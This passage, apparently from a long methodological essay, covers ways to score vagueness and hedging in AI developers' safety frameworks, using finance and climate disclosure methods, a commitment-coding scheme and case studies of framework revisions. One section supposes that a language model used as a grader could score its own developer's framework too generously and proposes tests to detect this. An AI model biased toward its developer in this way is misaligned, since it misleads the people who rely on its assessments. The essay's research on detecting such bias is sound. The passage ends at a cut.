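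6. Divide by length. Some researchers combine this step with a comparison of firm and hedged words. van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, subtracted uncertain words from confident ones and reported the difference per 100 words.
7. Check a sample by hand. Suppose the software finds 80 uses of "may" and a reader checks 40 of them at random. If 16 leave the developer free to decide whether to act, the best estimate for the whole document is 32. The reader should also check some sentences without a match, to see what the list missed.

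The scorer should then publish the most frequent matches along with the totals, because a few words account for a large share of almost any count. In a survey of the field, Loughran and McDonald (2016) report that 25 words, about 1% of their list of negative words, produced about 44% of the matches in company filings. If one of those words doesn't mean what the researcher assumed, the result could be wrong.

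In finance, researchers often reduce this problem by giving common words less weight. Loughran and McDonald's formula for the weight of a word in a document is:

(1 + log t) / (1 + log a) × log(N / d),

where t is how often the word occurs in the document, a is the average for all words in that document, N is the number of documents, and d is the number that contain the word. The weighting strengthened many of their results, but it would be a mistake here. If all twelve safety frameworks contain "may", the last part of the formula is log(12/12), which is zero. The word that matters most would count for nothing, so plain rates are better.

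### What goes wrong

The word "may" has at least three meanings in these documents. "Staff may report concerns anonymously" gives permission. "A future model may help an attacker" describes a possibility, and writing "will" instead would overstate what the developer knows. Only "we may pause the release" leaves the developer free to decide whether to act. A framework that discusses risks at length could therefore have a high hedge rate without containing any weak promises. "Will" is also ambiguous, since it can express a prediction, as in "models will become more capable", as well as a commitment. Counting only sentences in which the developer is the subject removes many of these errors. Software that ignores capital letters will also count the month of May as a hedge, which can inflate the count in a changelog that lists dates.

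Loughran and McDonald's list of uncertainty words would overcount hedges in a safety framework. Theil, Štajner and Stuckenschmidt (2018) point out in *Word Embeddings-Based Uncertainty Detection in Financial Disclosures* that the list mixes imprecise words, such as "may" and "somewhat", with words for real dangers, such as "risk" and "volatility". Every mention of risk management would therefore count as a hedge.

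Boilerplate, the standard wording a company repeats with little thought, can distort the rates. A legal disclaimer full of "may" and "could" raises the hedge rate, while pages of general background lower it. Loughran and McDonald left out exhibits partly for this reason, since the standard certificate a chief executive signs contains words like "untrue" and "fraud". Scorers can calculate the rate with and without such passages, and shouldn't rely on it if the two results differ widely.

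Numbers cause similar trouble, because a simple search for digits will also find page references, section numbers and version numbers. Hope and colleagues' method avoids most of these but deliberately counts dates, so a company could raise its score by adding a long changelog. The method also misses some of the figures that matter most in a safety framework, because none of its seven categories covers a plain quantity, such as a hundred deaths or a fourfold increase in computing power. A version for safety frameworks would need to add a category for quantities with units and leave out dates that aren't deadlines or baselines.

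Hedge rates are noisy in short documents. The median annual report in Loughran and McDonald's study had 20,000 words, and they excluded any under 2,000. The twelve safety frameworks that SaferAI scored average about nine pages each. Suppose a 2,000-word framework contains ten hedges, a rate of 5 per 1,000 words. If hedges occurred at random, the count could easily vary by about twice its square root, or six either way, so the rate could range from roughly 2 to 8 per 1,000. A 20,000-word document with the same rate would have 100 hedges and a range of 4 to 6 per 1,000. Hedges tend to cluster, so the true ranges are probably wider. Most differences between short frameworks will be too small to interpret.

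Word lists also become outdated. *The Effects of Sentiment Evolution in Financial Texts* found that the negative words in Loughran and McDonald's dictionary became less negative over time in annual reports. Quartz's *A 2011 finance dictionary is reshaping the words companies use* describes how companies have begun to adapt their wording to the dictionary. The dictionary gives the year each word was added to or removed from a list, so scorers can record which version they used.

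### Three passages from safety frameworks

The measures give quite different results for three passages that SaferAI's researchers discuss. The first is OpenAI's threshold for AI that improves itself, which is met when the company makes a generational improvement in its models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. The second is "meaningful uplift", the phrase many frameworks use for how much a model would have to help a malicious user. The third is xAI's statement that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system".

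| | OpenAI's self-improvement threshold | "Meaningful uplift" | xAI's shutdown statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak modals | None | None | One ("may") |
| Number | Yes, one fifth | No | Not a threshold |
| Unit | Yes, time compared with 2024 | No | Not a threshold |
| Measurement method | Incomplete | No | Not a threshold |
| Terms that Hope and colleagues would count | At least one, the date 2024 | None | None |

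The hedge rate works well for xAI, where the company can escape its promise because of the weak modal. It can't separate the other two passages, because "meaningful" is vague but isn't a modal. A scorer could add "meaningful", "appropriate" and "sufficient" to the list, but should count them separately because they make a statement less precise, while "may" makes it less firm.

OpenAI's threshold is far more precise than "meaningful uplift", but it still fails the strict test for a quantified threshold. A reader can measure elapsed time but has to judge what counts as a generational improvement, and "several months" has no exact length. Reporting how many thresholds have each of the three elements would be fairer than reporting only the share that have all three, because the share alone would count both OpenAI's threshold and "meaningful uplift" as zero.

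Hope and colleagues' method detects the year in OpenAI's threshold, which is the least important figure there, and probably misses the fraction. It would also credit OpenAI's biology threshold for comparing a model's help with the tools available in 2021, even though that threshold, too, depends on the word "meaningful".

xAI's phrase also shows why nobody should calculate rates for single sentences. One hedge in eight words is 125 per 1,000, about 29 times the average rate of weak modals in annual reports. If xAI changed "may" to "will", the rate would fall to zero, but xAI would still decide which system was "relevant" and how long "temporarily" lasted.

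### How well the measures worked in finance

Loughran and McDonald studied 50,115 annual reports that 8,341 companies filed between 1994 and 2008. They showed that a general-purpose list of negative words from Harvard works badly on financial text. Almost three-quarters of its matches were words such as "tax", "cost" and "vice" (as in vice-president), which aren't negative in an annual report. This is good evidence that each field needs its own word lists, and safety frameworks probably do too.

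They then tested their own lists against share prices. Companies that used more weak modals or more strong modals had slightly lower returns in the four days from the filing date, and more volatile shares over the next year. An increase of one standard deviation was associated with a return about 0.13 percentage points lower for weak modals and about 0.16 points lower for strong modals.

Companies that used more strong modals, like those that used more weak ones, were more likely to later disclose a serious weakness in their accounting controls. If weak modals signalled evasion and strong ones commitment, the two should have had opposite associations with these disclosures. The study shows that modal words carry some information about a company, but it doesn't support dividing one group by the other. For safety frameworks, the case for the modal ratio depends on the plain meaning of "may"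 and "will", which is a reasonable argument but doesn't validate the measure.

Share prices are an indirect test, because investors care about much more than wording. Theil and colleagues tested the uncertainty list directly on 1,000 sentences from annual reports. Two people labelled the first 100 as certain or uncertain and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.73, which is fairly good agreement. One of them then labelled the other 900. Of the 1,000 sentences, 130 were labelled uncertain.

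Theil and colleagues trained software to find those sentences using the words on the list. It flagged about 98 sentences, of which about 64 really were uncertain, a precision of 0.65. It missed about 66 others, so its recall, the share of uncertain sentences it found, was 0.49. Its overall accuracy was 90%, only slightly above the 87% it would have scored by calling every sentence certain. Adding thousands of related words raised precision to 0.69 and recall to 0.54. A scorer who relied on a similar list without checking by hand could miss half the hedges in a framework.

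Hope and colleagues compared their measure with human judgement. They took 95 risk disclosures of 1,200 to 2,000 words, with equal numbers from each fifth of the range of specificity scores, and asked accounting students to rate how specific each one was. The 94 ratings they received had a correlation of 0.51 with the software's scores, and the average rating rose steadily from the least specific fifth to the most specific. The measure therefore sorts documents into broad groups quite well, but it would be a poor way to rank twelve frameworks one by one, because its scores account for only about a quarter of the variation in the students' ratings.

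The same researchers also studied how investors responded to 14,865 annual reports from 2006 to 2011. On average, specific terms made up about 5% of the words in the risk section. When this proportion was one standard deviation higher, the share price moved by an extra 0.08 percentage points, up or down, in the three days around the filing. The average movement was 4%, so the effect was small. It was stronger for figures than for names, and strongest for sums of money and dates. The researchers also compared the companies' 2006 scores with price movements from 2001 to 2004, before the regulator required these disclosures, and found no effect. This makes it less likely that companies with higher scores simply had shares that always react more.

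More specific disclosures also seemed to help professional analysts. Hope and colleagues collected 627 cases in which Morgan Stanley analysts had published optimistic and pessimistic forecasts for a company's share price. A wide gap between the two should mean the main forecast is more likely to be wrong. This held for the fifth of companies with the most specific disclosures but not for the fifth with the least specific.

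These results support counting figures and names more strongly than counting modals. But they concern descriptions of risk, and a safety framework also contains promises. An investor can learn something from a supplier's name even if the company commits to nothing. In a safety framework, a sentence full of names and dates may still not commit the developer to anything.

### Firm wording that does not say what to do

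A text with few hedges can also leave its reader with little idea of what has to happen. In *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*, Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026) found this in reports from online tools that tell businesses how the AI Act applies to them. They ran six invented cases, such as a program that screens job applicants, through eight questionnaire-based tools and analysed the 48 resulting reports.

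Tao and colleagues measured hedging as the share of sentences containing at least one of 213 hedging expressions, taken from a research competition on detecting hedges. The compliance reports averaged 65%, compared with 13% to 23% in the collections of scientific text used to develop such methods. Tao and colleagues warn that this comparison gives only a sense of scale, because scientific prose and compliance reports serve different purposes. They also consider some hedging appropriate, since legal compliance can depend on facts the tool doesn't have.

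Their other measure was keyword loss of specificity, which Rostami and Karlsson had used on information-security policies. It starts from sentences containing words such as "must", "should" or "need", and asks how many fail to instruct the reader:

keyword sentences that are not instructions / all keyword sentences.

A loss of 0 means that every keyword sentence is an instruction, and 1 means that none is. Of the 220 keyword sentences in the reports, 168 were not instructions, so the loss was 0.76. Rostami and Karlsson had found a loss of 0.67 in 15 security policies and considered that poor.

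One sentence that failed was "You need to follow these transparency obligations under Article 50, point 2". It has a firm verb, and a simple search would count two numbers in it, but a business owner would still not know what to do. One sentence that passed was an instruction to the user to change what the system was for or limit its use.

The two measures often ranked the tools differently. Reports from the TÜV Risk Navigator had the fewest hedges, which appeared in an average of 34% of sentences, but the tool did poorly on keyword loss. About 71% of its text explained the legal reasoning, which can sound decisive without specifying any action. The AI Act Conformity Check had the lowest keyword loss, but its average was still 0.54.

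However, the results depend heavily on what counts as an instruction. When Tao and colleagues also accepted sentences that stated a legal duty without giving steps, the loss fell from 0.76 to 0.15. The TÜV tool's stated purpose is to classify risk, so naming the right duties may be enough. Report length also affects the hedging scores. One tool's reports averaged only 3.3 sentences, so a single hedge could change a report's score by about 30 percentage points.

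The broader definition fits safety frameworks better, because their readers want to know what the developer must do rather than find steps to follow themselves. "We will stop development" identifies the action without describing a procedure. An adapted version would therefore take every sentence in which the developer says it "will" or "must" do something, and calculate the share in which an outsider couldn't identify the action.

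Amazon's promise that its team "will apply appropriate safeguards" shows why the adapted measure would be useful. The sentence has a strong modal and no weak one, so it would improve Amazon's modal ratio, but it would count as a loss on the adapted measure because "appropriate" doesn't identify the action. Meta's promise to stop development would pass because it names the action. A word list can't distinguish the two promises because the difference is in what follows "will", so the scorer has to extract each commitment and examine its parts.

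## Extracting conditional commitments and classifying them with language models

A conditional commitment is a promise of the form "if X happens, we will do Y". Word counts handle such promises badly. If a word list counts "if" as a sign of uncertainty, "If a model fails this test, we will suspend its release" scores worse than "We will keep our models safe". Tao and colleagues treat "uncertain or conditional language" as a weakness in compliance reports, which is fair because a business should be able to learn from such a report whether a duty applies to it. But in a safety framework, a well-specified condition makes a promise easier to check, because outsiders know when the developer has to act.

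### A coding scheme

The scheme below breaks a conditional commitment into five scored fields, each worth up to two points.

| Field | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | None | An event that readers could interpret differently | An event with clear limits |
| Measurement of the trigger | No method | Part of a method, such as a possible indicator | A named test or data source, and the result that counts |
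| Action | None | A general type of action, such as "safeguards" | A step that an outsider could recognise |
| Responsible actor | Nobody | The company, even if only by implication | A named post or body |
| Deadline or duration | None | A partial limit | A date or a fixed period |

The completeness score is:

points / 10.

The invented promise about a virology test would get 10 out of 10. Under that promise, the chief risk officer suspends a release within two days if a model scores above 60%.

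The coder records exceptions in a sixth field, which is left out of the sum because the best entry is often "none" and a company shouldn't earn points for adding an exception. The entry is "none stated", "limited" if an outsider could check whether the exception applies, or "open" if the developer can set the promise aside at its discretion. A promise might then score "6/10, open exception". The coder also copies the main verb, because a promise can be complete and still be weak if the verb is "may".

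Some conditions could be recorded as either part of the trigger or an exception. "If A, we will stop unless B" means the same as "if A and not B, we will stop", so two coders could easily record B differently. A simple rule is to put everything that must be true before the duty begins under the trigger, and anything that can cancel the duty afterwards under exceptions.

No evidence supports giving the five fields equal weight. A deadline matters a great deal for suspending a release but hardly at all for a permanent ban. Scorers should therefore publish the score for each field along with the total.

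### Naver's evaluations and Meta's promise to stop

A table in Naver's *AI Safety Framework* (2024) sets the evaluation cycle for the company's most capable systems at "every 3 months, or when performance increases by 6x". These are two commitments, so each needs its own column. Meta's promise to stop development comes from version 1.1 of its *Frontier AI Framework*. The scores cover only each promise and the passages directly attached to it. A full coding would also search the rest of each framework for the missing details, which could raise the scores.

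| Field | Naver: test every three months | Naver: test after a sixfold rise | Meta: stop development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 2: three months pass | 2: performance rises sixfold | 1: a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk |
| Measurement | 2: the calendar | 1: computing power is a possible indicator | 0: no test |
| Action | 1: an evaluation, with no named tests | 1: an evaluation, with no named tests | 2: stop development |
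| Actor | 1: Naver, by implication | 1: Naver, by implication | 1: "we" |
| Deadline or duration | 2: every quarter | 1: before the next quarterly test | 0: neither |
| Completeness | 8/10 | 6/10 | 4/10 |
| Exceptions | None stated | None stated | None stated |
| Main verb or phrase | "Our goal is" | "will" | "will" |

Naver's quarterly promise scores so well partly because a date serves as its trigger, measurement and deadline. For the same reason, routine duties will usually outscore promises about rare events, so it is fairer to compare the two groups separately.

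The quarterly promise is also less firm than it appears in the framework's table. On a web page about the framework, Naver (2024) writes that its "goal is to have AI systems evaluated quarterly", but that systems "will be assessed" early after a sixfold rise. A scorer who read only the table would miss this difference. The word "or" in the table is also ambiguous, because it could mean that Naver may choose between the two triggers. In its press release, Naver calls the test after a sixfold rise an "extra evaluation", so the company apparently means to do both.

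The sixfold trigger has an exact number but no settled way to measure it. Naver suggests that computing power can serve as an indicator, since larger systems usually perform better. If Naver relied on computing power alone, a model that improved through better training methods would not trigger a test. Anthropic's 2024 policy partly avoided this problem by also counting algorithmic progress.

Naver has since published *AI Safety Framework 2.0*, which it describes as "service-centered". Edaily, a South Korean news outlet, reports that the new criteria consider context as well as performance. The scores above therefore apply only to the 2024 text.

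Of the three commitments, Meta's has the clearest action and the least testable trigger. Under a literal reading, a model can't "uniquely enable" an attack if a rival's model offers the same help. Meta may instead have meant a comparison with older tools such as search engines, which would make the trigger much easier to meet, but it didn't specify a comparison in that sentence. *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the commitment as "very high-level", which is consistent with its score of 4 out of 10.

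Meta's commitment is more stringent than Naver's despite its lower score, because stopping development would be a far greater burden on a company than running another evaluation.

Coding by field also shows what changed when Meta revised the promise in 2026. The trigger in Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* is broader because a model only has to "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario, which it can do without being the only source of help. But Meta no longer commits to "stop development and implement" a table of measures, only to implement the measures. The score for the action therefore falls from 2 to 1 unless the table contains an equally clear step.

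### The closest precedent: cheap talk about climate

Bingler, Kraus and colleagues (2024), in *How cheap talk in climate disclosures relates to climate initiatives, corporate emissions*, trained a classifier to separate specific climate commitments from vague ones and applied it to company reports. They call the vague commitments "cheap talk".

The researchers started with ClimateBERT, a small language model trained on about two million paragraphs of climate news, research abstracts and company reports. They then trained it further on paragraphs that they and their students had labelled. One set of labels recorded whether a paragraph contained a commitment or action, and another whether it was specific. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for climate_specificity* lists 1,000 paragraphs for training the specificity classifier and 320 for testing it.

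For each annual report, the cheap talk index is:

non-specific commitment paragraphs / all commitment paragraphs.

A report with 40 commitment paragraphs, 26 of them non-specific, would have an index of 0.65.

Bingler and colleagues analysed 14,584 annual reports for 2010 to 2020 from the 1,543 companies in the MSCI World Index, a list of large companies in developed countries. Climate commitments increased by nearly 20% over the decade, and the ratio of non-specific to specific commitments rose by almost 80%.

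After allowing for differences in companies' finances, Bingler and colleagues also found that the index was 3.6 percentage points lower at companies targeted by Climate Action 100+, a campaign by large investors, and 3.9 points higher at companies that publicly supported a voluntary disclosure standard. These are only correlations, because investors choose their targets and companies choose which standards to support. Still, they are a reason not to assume that signing up to a voluntary standard makes a company's promises more specific.

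Companies with more cheap talk also increased their total emissions faster between 2017 and 2020, which suggests that the index reflects how companies act as well as how they write. The link did not appear over the full decade, so the evidence is mixed.

Researchers usually report the accuracy of such classifiers as an F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

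*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Calamai, Balalau and Suchanek, 2025) lists the original scores as 77 out of 100 for specificity and 81 for commitments, averaged over the possible labels. These scores are good enough to detect a large trend across thousands of reports but too low for judging one company, since a company with 40 commitment paragraphs could have around nine with the wrong specificity label.

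A scorer also couldn't simply run the climate classifier on a safety framework, because it was built for a different subject and its definition of specificity is too broad. The example on the dataset card is a paragraph explaining which emissions count as "Scope 3", and it is labelled "specific" although it promises nothing. The cheap talk index excludes such paragraphs by looking only at those that the other classifier marks as commitments. But a paragraph can combine a firm promise with technical detail about something else, and it may be labelled "specific" because of that detail. *Discourse vs emissions* (2025), a study that reused the classifiers on American companies, explains that they work on paragraphs and not on whole reports. Safety frameworks need a still smaller unit, the single commitment.

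### How well general language models do the same task

A scorer no longer has to train a classifier, because a general language model can label text from written instructions, with or without a few examples. Calamai and colleagues compared both approaches on the climate data. The F1 scores below have a margin of error of about five points.

| Method | Specificity | Commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 48.9 | 48.5 |
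| Word frequencies | 72.4 | 72.7 |
| DistilRoBERTa, a small model trained on the labelled paragraphs | 77.5 | 81.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini, instructions only | 71.6 | 67.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instructions only | 76.5 | 64.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, instructions only | 68.0 | 50.7 |

The larger Llama model did worse than the smaller one on both tasks, and on commitments it barely beat random guessing. A model's size or general reputation is therefore a poor reason to trust its labels. The simple word-frequency method did surprisingly well, which Calamai and colleagues take as a sign that many examples are easy.

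Kurfalı, Zahra and colleagues (2025), in *Climate-Eval*, tested nine open models on the specificity labels. The average F1 score rose from 0.58 with instructions alone to 0.69 with five examples in the prompt, and the best models reached 0.79. Results also depend on how researchers set up the test. When Yu, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Climate-ModernBERT*, retrained ClimateBERT on the same tasks, it scored only 67.8 for specificity and 70.9 for commitments.

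The general models in these comparisons are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and current ones would probably do better. But a stronger model can't fix unreliable labels. Calamai and colleagues examined 503 cases across all their climate datasets in which GPT-4o-mini disagreed with the official human label. The model was clearly wrong in 44.6% of them, the label was clearly wrong in 16.6%, and the right answer was debatable in the other 38.8%.

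Of 20 disagreements checked in the commitments data, nine came from gaps in the guidelines, which left unclear whether descriptions of company values, governance structures or existing processes count as commitments. Safety frameworks contain many such descriptions.

### Validating a current model

The twelve frameworks that SaferAI scored are short enough for two people to code by hand. A language model is useful when scorers want to code every revision as it appears or add hundreds of pages of system cards. The scorers still need human labels to measure how often the model is wrong.

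The work starts with a codebook that defines every field and score and gives examples of borderline cases. For example, "We test our models before release" could be a promise or a description of current practice. Labeling such sentences separately, as "described practice", would let readers see how much the results depend on them.

Two people should then code the same sample, perhaps 200 commitments from several developers, without seeing each other's labels or the model's. Tao and colleagues had two people code compliance tools independently, but calculated no agreement statistic because the task was small. The statistic is essential here because the human labels are the standard for judging the model. After calculating their agreement, the coders can discuss their differences and settle on a final label for each commitment. They should write and revise the prompt using other commitments,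 so that the sample remains a fair test.

The coders should also read a few whole frameworks and list every commitment they find. If the sample comes only from commitments the model extracted, nobody will notice the ones it missed.

Suppose the question is whether a commitment has a testable trigger, and the results for 200 commitments are as follows.

| | People: testable | People: not testable |
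|---|---|---|
| Model: testable | 40 | 20 |
| Model: not testable | 10 | 130 |

The model's precision is 40/60, or 67%, and its recall is 40/50, or 80%. Its labels match the people's labels on 170 of the 200 commitments, or 85%.

The people label 25% of the triggers testable and the model labels 30% testable, so chance agreement is (0.25 × 0.30) + (0.75 × 0.70) = 0.60. Observed agreement is 0.85, so Cohen's kappa is (0.85 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.625. If the two people had a kappa of about 0.6 with each other, the model does about as well as another person would, and a clearer codebook would probably help more than a better model. If their kappa was 0.9, the model isn't ready to use.

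The same table can correct a total. The model overstates the share of testable triggers, 30% instead of 25%, because it wrongly accepts 20 of the 150 untestable ones, or 13.3%. For a larger set of documents, the estimated true share is:

(model's share − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate).

In the example, this gives (0.30 − 0.133) / (0.80 − 0.133) = 0.25. The correction assumes that the model makes errors at the same rates in every document. It could be misleading if, say, the model makes more errors on one developer's writing style, so scorers should compare error rates between developers.

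For every label, the model should also quote the passage it relied on, or return "not stated". Ordinary software can check that the quotation appears in the document and reject the label if it doesn't. This catches invented quotations but not misreadings, which a person still has to look for. Quotations make that much faster, because the reviewer can compare a label with one passage instead of searching the whole document.

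A language model can give different answers to the same question. Scorers should run it at least five times on every commitment, use the most common label and report how often the labels changed. They should then check whether the results change when they reword the instructions, reverse the order of the possible answers and swap the examples. If a developer's completeness score moves from 45% to 60% when only the wording of the prompt changes, a ten-point lead over a rival doesn't show that its commitments are more complete. Stable results can still be wrong, since a model can make the same mistake every time.

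Scorers should publish the codebook, prompts and exact model version. They should test each new version of the model against the human labels, because otherwise a change in the model could be mistaken for a change in the framework.

### When a model grades its own developer

Several companies with safety frameworks also make the models a scorer would most likely use. An OpenAI model might grade OpenAI's framework too generously, and a Claude model might do the same for Anthropic's. A model could acquire a bias toward its developer from its training data or from the developer's fine-tuning. If the company used an earlier version of the model to help draft the framework, the model might also score the framework higher because the prose resembles its own. A model might instead grade its developer too harshly if training has made it especially careful not to promote that developer. The climate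 studies did not test for bias in either direction.

The simplest test of whether a model favors its developer is to attribute the same commitment to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and an invented company, changing only the name. If a Claude model gives higher scores when the name is Anthropic, the name caused the increase. The test works best on single commitments, because a whole framework contains other clues to the developer, such as the title "Responsible Scaling Policy". It can't detect a preference for the developer's writing style, since the style stays the same.

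Scorers can look for that preference by having models from several developers grade every framework. Suppose developer A's model gives A's framework 62% and the other frameworks an average of 50%, while the other models give A's framework 55% and the rest 48%. A's model is seven points more generous to A than the other models are, but it is also two points more generous to everyone else. The estimate of favouritism is:

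(62 − 55) − (50 − 48) = 5 points.

Five points could still be noise, or A's model might classify text containing A's technical terms more accurately than the others do. The human labels can help distinguish these explanations. If A's model labels A's triggers as testable when both people judged them untestable, and rarely makes that mistake for other companies, favouritism is the more likely explanation.

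Banning each model from grading its own developer would give the companies different graders, some stricter than others. It is fairer to use the same group of models for every framework and publish each model's scores separately. The group can include a model from a company outside the comparison, but that model isn't necessarily neutral, since its developer may compete with the companies being graded.

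## Whether the tools detect lawyered vagueness

If a developer replaces a firm promise with an escapable one, a good measure of specificity should fall. Four revisions can be used to test this because both the old and the new wording are public. Anthropic made two, and xAI and Google DeepMind made one each. The test covers only the passages that changed, since a rate for a whole document would mostly reflect text that stayed the same.

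### Anthropic's thresholds, October 2024

In the first version of its RSP, Anthropic promised stronger safeguards, called ASL-3, for any model that showed early signs of being able to replicate itself. The trigger was a 50% success rate on a list of tasks in an appendix. In version 2.0, Anthropic turned self-replication into a "checkpoint", which leads to more testing and faster preparation but doesn't automatically require stronger safeguards. It also set a new threshold for AI research. A model could reach it by doing all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, or by causing a "dramatic acceleration" in effective scaling (a measure of computing power and algorithmic progress), which Anthropic put at about a thousandfold in a year.

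SaferAI cut Anthropic's grade from 2.2 to 1.9 out of 5, objecting that qualitative descriptions had replaced precise definitions.

A hedge count would have missed this change because neither definition contains a weak modal. A count of numbers would have missed it too, since each definition contains one main figure. Coding the commitment works better. The old trigger scores 2 out of 2 for measurement because it had a list of tasks and a pass mark. The new one scores 1 at most because Anthropic gave a figure for only one of the two routes and named no test for either.

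SaferAI may have overrated the old wording, though. Another passage in the first version suggested that the tasks were only illustrative, and after a model had passed an evaluation, Anthropic could decide that the evaluation had been too conservative. One reader who compared the two versions agreed that the new one was vaguer, but found it clearly weaker on only two of four points: the threshold for AI research and the safeguards on released models.

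### xAI's final framework, August 2025

xAI's revision is the easiest to detect by counting words. Stelling and colleagues compared the draft of February 2025 with the final framework and found that xAI had changed "would" to "may" in its commitments. In the draft, xAI committed to notifying law enforcement "immediately". In the final text, it wrote "we may notify". The draft also committed xAI to having outside experts test its safeguards by attacking them. In the final text, xAI says only that it "may also provide" such experts with unredacted versions of its publications.

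SaferAI lowered xAI's marks for outside checks on safeguards, external audit, handling incidents and sharing information.

A hedge count would find every new "may", but it could exaggerate the change, because "would" isn't a firm promise either, especially in a draft. A count of numbers would show nothing in these passages. Commitment coding would record that the promise to notify law enforcement lost its deadline as well as its firmer verb.

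xAI's promise of outside testing is harder to track because the company deleted it. The new text contains nothing to count, so a scorer would have to compare the two versions to notice the loss. The same problem arises with OpenAI. Its first framework had a dedicated workstream for finding new categories of risk, and Stelling and colleagues found no equivalent in the current one.

SaferAI's overall score for xAI fell only from 18% to 16%. This small change hides two large ones. The score for risk identification rose by 17 points, from 5% to 22%. Since the four dimensions count equally, the other three must have lost about 25 points between them:

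(17 − 25) / 4 = −2.

Rounding could change the 25 by a few points, and some of the movement may come from SaferAI's scorers changing their standards. Still, a reader who saw only the totals would conclude that xAI had barely changed its framework.

### Google DeepMind's version 3.0

Google DeepMind loosened its framework in several ways between versions 2.0 and 3.0. The table is based on the comparison by Stelling and colleagues. A safety case is a structured argument that a system poses an acceptable risk.

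| Passage | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 | What would detect the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for AI research | "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" from 2020–2024 rates | "substantially accelerating from historical rates" | Number count |
| Thresholds for cyberattacks | Two, with quantitative benchmarks | One shared definition | Number count |
| Safety cases | "will be updated" | "may be updated if deemed necessary" | Hedge count |
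| Oversight | Three named councils | "appropriate governance function" | Count of named organisations |
| Monitoring after release | Four kinds of evidence, including misuse incidents | "post-market monitoring" | Commitment coding, under "action" |
| Competitors | No provision | Small increases in risk relative to competitors can justify a release | Commitment coding, under "exceptions" |

No single count would detect more than two of the six changes. Simply counting numbers would also overstate how specific the "2x" is, because "e.g." made it an example rather than a limit.

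SaferAI lowered Google DeepMind's marks for risk tolerance, capability thresholds, monitoring of safeguards, and advisory bodies, but the overall score was 20% both in July 2025 and in the later paper.

Risk identification rose from 17% to 22%, an offsetting gain that added about 1.25 points to the total. The other three dimensions must have lost roughly five points combined, although rounding means the true loss could be anywhere from almost zero to ten.

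The gain most likely comes from coverage of known risks. Stelling and colleagues credit Google DeepMind as the only company to cover all four risk areas they suggest: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and automated AI research. However, OpenAI gained as much without changing its text, so more generous scoring could explain the whole gain.

The weights make this kind of trade easy. Coverage of known risks is worth 5% of the total. Advice and challenge is also worth 5%, but SaferAI divides it among six criteria, only one of which concerns advisory committees. If the six have equal weights, that one is worth about 0.8% of the total. A company could lose every mark for its advisory committees and make up the loss with 17 more points on coverage.

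The scores for individual criteria aren't fully reliable either. Stelling and colleagues state that the change from "will" to "may" lowered Google DeepMind's mark for monitoring its safeguards. In their results, that mark is still 75%, the highest of any company, and they justify it by quoting the sentence that contains "may be updated if deemed necessary".

### Anthropic's pause commitment, February 2026

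Before version 3.0, Anthropic described the RSP as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm "unless we have implemented safety and security measures" that keep the risks acceptable. GovAI reports that the new version drops this language. Anthropic now promises some safeguards whatever its rivals do, and recommends the more demanding ones for the whole industry.

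Anthropic explained its reasons at length. The main one was a collective action problem. Anthropic argued that if a careful company pauses while others continue, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Another reason was that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could require very expensive safeguards or even a pause. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, also argued that the highest security standards aren't currently achievable.

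GovAI's reviewers, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, agree that the collective action problem is real, but say Anthropic should then push harder for regulation. They say it also could have made more promises that don't depend on rivals, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals. They think a pause would have been a credible warning to the world, and that a published report concluding the risk is too high while defending the decision to continue would not have the same effect.

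Others object to the broken promise itself. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical essay, examines how much Anthropic benefited from people who acted on its earlier commitments. The Future of Life Institute wants Anthropic to reverse the change, and its reviewers call the wider retreat from pause commitments a "moving goalpost".

The old commitment was never as firm as it looked, because Anthropic had reserved the right in a footnote to lower its safeguards if competitors didn't adopt similar ones. According to GovAI, the first version limited this to an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version extended it to any rival that passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund became more positive about version 3.0, partly because they prefer an honest statement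 of limits to a promise that Anthropic wouldn't keep.

The text tools give a misleading picture of this revision. On the coding scheme for conditional commitments, the old promise gets 5 out of 10:

- 1 for the trigger, because "capable of causing catastrophic harm" is open to interpretation
- 0 for measurement
- 2 for the action, which is not to train or deploy the model
- 1 for the actor
- 1 for duration, because the ban lasts until the safeguards are ready

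The new promise to publish a Risk Report every three to six months scores 9, losing a point only because the actor is "we". If these were Anthropic's only two promises, replacing the first with the second would raise its average from 5 to 9. The count of numbers would also rise, because the new promise includes a reporting interval. A hedge count wouldn't register the loss of the pause, because the old sentence contained no hedge.

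This revision reduced the policy's stringency more than its specificity, because Anthropic is fairly clear about what it no longer promises. Average scores can't show such a change, so to detect it a scorer has to match the commitments in the old and new versions and mark each one as kept, strengthened, weakened or removed.

### How the overall scores moved

All four revisions made some important wording looser or removed a promise. The scores responded as follows.

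| Revision | SaferAI, overall | AI Safety Index, overall |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | 2.2 to 1.9 out of 5 | First edition came later |
| xAI, August 2025 | 18% to 16% | 1.23 to 1.17 |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | 20% to 20% | 1.76 to 2.08 |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | The paper covers only the older version | 2.67 to 2.66 |

The Future of Life Institute grades much more than frameworks, so its overall scores could change for many other reasons. But its separate grade for Anthropic's framework rose after the company dropped the pause commitment. AI Lab Watch mostly rates conduct, so its scores can't settle whether scorecards detect lawyered vagueness.

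SaferAI found the changes by reading the old and new text side by side, and its written comparisons were far more informative than any of these totals. Averaging the scores lost most of that information.

### Escapes that contain no hedge

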